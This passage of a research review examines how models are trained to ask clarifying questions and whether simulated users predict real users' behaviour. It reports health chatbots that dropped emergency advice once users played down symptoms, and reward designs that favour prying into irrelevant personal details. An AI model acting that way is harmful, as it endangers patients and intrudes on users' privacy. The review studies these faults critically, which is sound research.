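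A low rate of asking questions can also reflect poor judgement. CIGAsk asked a question only 9.4% of the time on NQ Open, a set of factual questions that real people typed into Google. Li and colleagues present this as evidence of restraint. But the AmbigQA questions come from the same collection, and annotators judged more than half of those ambiguous, so the model may have missed many chances to ask.

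No single rate of asking questions will suit everyone. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that a request that is ambiguous coming from one person may be clear coming from another. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's usual budget doesn't need to ask about it again. Labeling the request itself as ambiguous or clear misses this difference between users. The right penalty also depends on the stakes, since failing to ask about insulin can do far more harm than asking a needless question about dinner.

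### Asking for personal information

Training can also encourage a model to collect information it doesn't need. One of the invented people in STaR-GATE is Zara, an astrophysicist who enjoys sailing and exchanges mysterious letters with a stranger. GPT-4's gold reply to her question about preparing for a job interview mentions both the sailing and the letters. The reward favours conversations that make this reply more probable, so it would favour a question that uncovered the letters, even though they have nothing to do with the interview.

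Zhang, Bao and colleagues recognise this danger and argue that DialogGRPO reduces it by rewarding only information required for the final answer. In practice, the method rewards any detail in the person's original, complete request. People often include details that make no difference, and the immediate reward increases with each one the model recovers, up to the cap. The lookahead reward doesn't correct this, because it also measures how many of the request's details the answer covers.

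DialogGRPO also applies the same penalty λ to every question, whether it asks which part of town someone wants to eat in or asks about their health or income. In the value-of-information formula, the cost c(q) can differ between questions, so a developer could set it higher for sensitive ones. A high enough cost would stop the model from asking Zara about her letters, while the insulin question would still be worth asking because the answer could save the patient's life. A simple ban on medical questions would prevent the model from asking either.

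Zhang, Bao and colleagues recommend that products using such models limit what the model may request, check questions about sensitive subjects, and give people a clear way to decline. In their own training, however, the simulated user never says that a question is too personal, so the model gets no practice in continuing without the answer.

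## Whether simulated users stand in for real ones

Real people are less obliging than DialogGRPO's simulated user, so a model trained with it may help them less than its scores suggest.

Researchers use simulated users anyway, partly to save time and money. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, tested health chatbots this way and finished each round in a few hours. They estimate the same work would have taken weeks or months by hand. Simulation also makes tests repeatable, because a simulated user can bring the same hidden facts to two models, whereas a person who has discussed a problem with one model knows more about it when they reach the second. It also lets researchers test a half-trained model without risking harm to a real patient from bad advice.

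### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

To replace a layperson completely, a simulated user would have to volunteer the same facts, answer questions in the same way, give up at the same point and make the same final decision. Comparing two models requires less. Let U₁ be real user-with-model accuracy after a model has learned to ask questions, and U₀ the figure before. If a simulator overestimates these by b₁ and b₀, the benefit of training appears to be

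(U₁ + b₁) − (U₀ + b₀) = (U₁ − U₀) + (b₁ − b₀)

If a simulator overestimates accuracy by the same amount before and after training, it still measures the benefit of training correctly. That is unlikely here, because a simulated user who answers every question perfectly helps only a model that asks questions. In a hypothetical example, training raises accuracy from 50% to 60% with real users and from 55% to 80% with simulated ones. The simulator overestimates the original model's accuracy by only 5 points, but it makes a 10-point benefit look like 25.

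### ChatBench's simulated user

Chang and colleagues compared a simulated user with the people in ChatBench. GPT-4o played the user. It received one of the study's questions, wrote a first message to the chatbot, and after each reply either wrote another message or chose an answer. The researchers then trained this simulator on the real conversations about 237 questions to reproduce people's messages and answers, including their mistakes. They tested it on the other 159 questions, running ten simulated conversations per question with each chatbot.

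The table shows how well three methods predicted real users' accuracy on each test question. The average error is the average distance between the predicted and real accuracy.

| Prediction based on | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8b | Average error, GPT-4o (points) | Average error, Llama-3.1-8b (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-alone accuracy (free text) | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
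| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

Before training, the simulator was GPT-4o playing someone who needed help with questions that it could mostly answer itself. It predicted which questions people would find hard less accurately than testing without a user did. It made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how often people would succeed.

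Training helped a lot, but for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than the model-alone score (0.65 against 0.61). Some of the remaining error is noise, since as few as five people answered some questions. The test was also fairly easy, because the new questions came from the same subjects and the simulator talked to the same two chatbots. The test does not show whether the simulator could predict how people would do with a chatbot that often asks questions, which ChatBench's chatbots were not trained to do.

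### How the rules shape the result

The designer of a simulated user has to decide what it reveals and when. VagueBench's simulated user always supplies a hidden fact when a question matches it. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, and they say their gains are probably an upper bound.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a request has five hidden facts and the model asks about them one at a time. VagueBench's user supplies all five. If 10% of the remaining people leave at each question, and those who stay give a usable answer 70% of the time, the model obtains on average

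0.7 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 2.6

facts, and 41% of people leave before the end.

The rule can also make the simulated user less helpful than a person. The simulated user never reveals more than the question asked for, but a person asked about the occasion for a dinner might mention the budget too. People may also discover what they want during the conversation, while VagueBench fixes the simulated user's preferences in advance. The gains are probably too high, but the size of the error is unknown.

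A simulated user's personality can matter as much as its knowledge. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining, with GPT-4.1 playing the human. Letting this simulated human take part as an equal partner raised success rates by an average of 8.4 points across five models. When GPT-4.1 was also the agent, its success rate in bargaining rose from 7.4% to 33.3%.

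The researchers then varied only the simulated person's manner, using three personas for each kind of task. In bargaining, the success rate differed by 63 percentage points between the best and worst personas, or 17 of the 27 tasks, which was a larger difference than that between having a partner and having none. The range was 33 points in research and 22 in coding, but under 7 in the three customer-service areas.

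### How SIM-UT and HAS-Bench check realism

The SIM-UT team based its simulated users on the people who use three health chatbots on WhatsApp: a hearing service in South Africa, a diabetes and lifestyle coach in Kenya, and a respiratory screening programme in India. Each simulated user had a persona, such as a busy parent, and a scenario, such as a child who develops a stiff neck after an ear infection. Some knew their medicines only by colour and shape, and some mixed Hindi with English.

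Local experts who run the chatbots examined samples of earlier conversations with real users, then reviewed the simulated ones over several rounds until they considered them representative. HAS-Bench uses broader but less specific checks. Software confirmed that each task could run, a panel of language models judged whether it was solvable and realistic, and human reviewers checked a sample for realism and natural interaction. HAS-Bench also repeated some tests with three other models as the simulated user.

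The SIM-UT check is better suited to a particular public, because local experts know how their users write. But neither team measured how closely its simulated users matched real people on the same tasks. Swapping one model for another can show that a result doesn't depend on a single simulator, but it can't detect a fault that all the simulators share. *HAS-BENCH* describes its results as showing the value of human participation, although language models played all the humans in its experiments.

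Experts can also be a poor standard for judging simulated laypeople. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) reports choosing a simulated patient by comparing several models with three physicians who played patients. A physician knows which symptoms matter, so a simulator that resembles one may volunteer facts that a layperson would leave out.

How much realism a test needs depends on its purpose. SIM-UT was mainly meant to find faults, and it found a serious one. The chatbots recognised emergencies but then withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms. In one conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. When she added that she had felt a few small movements and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot replied that this could be normal. In Kenya, the chatbot initially maintained its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After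 changes to its instructions and the surrounding software, it did so in all nine.

A plausible conversation can reveal this fault even if few patients would say exactly that, but it can't show how often the fault would harm someone. Mittal and colleagues told their simulated users to push back because such users are otherwise too cooperative, so how often they push back reflects the study's design. The two lead authors also work for the company that developed SIM-UT. The local experts judged realism without a numerical comparison.

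The simulation itself caused an error in the first three Kenyan rounds. Every simulated user wrote from the same WhatsApp contact, so the chatbot carried information from one scenario into the next. At one point it addressed a farmer as the new mother from the previous conversation. The team fixed this before the fourth round, but the error makes the earlier scores hard to interpret.

### What people volunteer

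Comparing simulators directly with people reveals differences that reading transcripts might miss. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service problems to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators made the agent's job easier than people did.

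The simulators tended to supply more information at once than real users. A typical simulated customer gave a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one might ask for help with "a return under Sarah". Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and its messages were polite about three times as often. An agent that receives everything at the start rarely needs to ask questions, so a test with such users would hide the weakness VagueBench was built to expose.

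Making the simulator more realistic was difficult. A prompt based on the differences the researchers had found made GPT-5-mini more like people in some respects but less like them overall. The agent also succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to realism. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

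The people in this study were acting too. They received instructions describing a customer's aim, so they may have been more patient than someone who had actually lost money on a flight. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large difference between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing.

### How people respond to a wrong answer

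A language model playing a layperson may notice mistakes that a real layperson often can't. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot agreed or disagreed with a user's claim, had several models write the user's next message, and compared their versions with what the user actually wrote.

One real user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because to an outside observer the fall takes forever, while the black hole evaporates in a finite time. The chatbot agreed that the observer never sees the object cross. The user then repeated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna, playing the same user, refuted the claim it was supposed to hold by objecting that the infinite time came from the choice of coordinates.

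When the chatbot endorsed a claim that was probably wrong, real users who replied pushed back 12.2% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Luna. A test with Luna as the patient could therefore greatly overstate how often people would push back when a chatbot agrees with their mistaken diagnosis. It would then overestimate r, the share of people who end up right without a correct answer from the model.

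Simulators differ in whether disagreement makes them push back more. Real users pushed back more after disagreement (20.5%) than after agreement (8.2%), while Luna did so 27.1% of the time in both cases. Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement much as people did, but pushed back more than twice as often overall. Luna's result depends on how one counts replies such as "I meant...", which may correct a misunderstanding or politely insist. Language models did all the labelling, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 12.2% and 58.1% is large.

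### When people give up

People who lose patience are harder to simulate, because a simulator usually has a task to complete. SIM-UT's simulated users could end a conversation early, but did so mainly when satisfied. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were free to leave. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

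Chen gave a simulator each real conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. The simulator was accurate for people who eventually bought. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Simulated customers asked about the price when real ones said they were busy.

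Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the average error to about a fifth, but it then made eventual buyers too reluctant. The instruction made it sound less interested without helping it predict which customers would lose interest. The method also cannot directly measure customers who leave without replying, because every comparison starts from a message that the real customer sent.

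Someone seeking medical help has more reason to stay than someone hearing a sales pitch, so these rates may not apply to patients. But the same kind of error would matter for a model that asks questions. If simulated patients always stay for the thirteenth question, training doesn't reward the model for asking about insulin first unless the designer adds a penalty for length.

### Trying the trained model with people

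These differences would matter less if models trained with unrealistic simulated users still worked well with real people. To test this, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept the rest of the training the same. One simulated user was an ordinary model told to play a user, and another was a model trained on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT.

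Training with the ordinary simulator raised the assistant's score in simulated conversations from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The researchers then had 283 people work on writing tasks and compare replies from two assistants side by side. But people preferred the assistant trained with the ordinary simulator to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time.

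Larger models were not significantly better at simulating users when they were only prompted to play the part, but they were when trained on real users' messages. Greater general ability evidently doesn't ensure better imitation. The best simulator also depends on the purpose. The successful one was built in much the same way as UserLM-8B, which did poorly on Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, where users had to follow detailed instructions.

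Training with an ordinary simulator can still help real people. CollabLLM was trained that way, and its users rated their documents more highly. The two studies used different models and rewards, so they don't contradict each other. But a model's high score with the simulator it was trained on is weak evidence that it will help people.

### What a convincing trial would compare

Existing experiments with real people each supply part of the trial that would settle whether training a model to ask helps laypeople.

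| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford medical trial | Access to a model | People's final conclusions and choice of care |
| Fitbit experiment | Whether the chatbot interviewed the user | Accuracy of the chatbot's diagnoses |
| CollabLLM | Training for longer conversations | People's ratings and time spent |
| Suh and colleagues | The simulated user in training | People's preferences between replies |

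A convincing trial would randomly assign laypeople to a model trained to ask for missing information or to the same model without that training, and measure their final decisions. A third group would use their usual resources, to show whether either version was better than no model. A fourth could use the model without that training, but prompted to ask questions, since the training is worth the expense only if it does better than a prompt.

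Training may also improve a model's answers without improving its questions, as DialogGRPO's results on complete requests suggest. The researchers should therefore test both versions on the full written questions too. If M₁ and M₀ are model-alone accuracy with and without the training, the outcome gap shrinks by

(U₁ − U₀) − (M₁ − M₀)

Suppose the accuracy of users working with a model rises from 50% to 62%, while the model's accuracy alone rises from 85% to 90%. Users gain 12 points, but the gap between the two shrinks by only 7, from 35 to 28. Transcripts would help show whether those 7 points came from facts that the model's questions uncovered.

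Participants should work from a real problem rather than a tidy written case, which would already include much of what they need to notice and describe. For the cyclist's problem, researchers could give people a bicycle with a new chain and worn sprockets and ask them to choose a replacement part. For medicine, they could recruit people with real symptoms and compare their decisions with a later clinical assessment. In some cases, the person should be right to suspect a harmless cause, so that the trial also measures needless alarm.

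The results must include people who abandon the conversation, along with whatever decision they made. Otherwise a model could appear to succeed because everyone who disliked its questions had left. User ratings cannot replace the decision as a measure because, as Mittal and colleagues point out, a patient who has just played down a symptom will welcome a reassuring reply.

Such a trial can be modest in size. If half the people using the untrained model decide correctly, detecting a rise to 60% requires about 385 people per version, assuming one decision each and the usual 80% chance of finding a real difference. Detecting a rise to 55% requires about 1,560 per version. At ChatBench's base pay of $5, the 770 people needed for the first comparison would cost $3,850, before bonuses, fees and staff time. Recruiting patients and checking their diagnoses would cost far more.

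Researchers could still use simulated users for most of the preliminary work. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having real people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A team could also publish the simulator's predicted difference between the two versions before recruiting anyone, so that the trial tests the simulator as well as the training.
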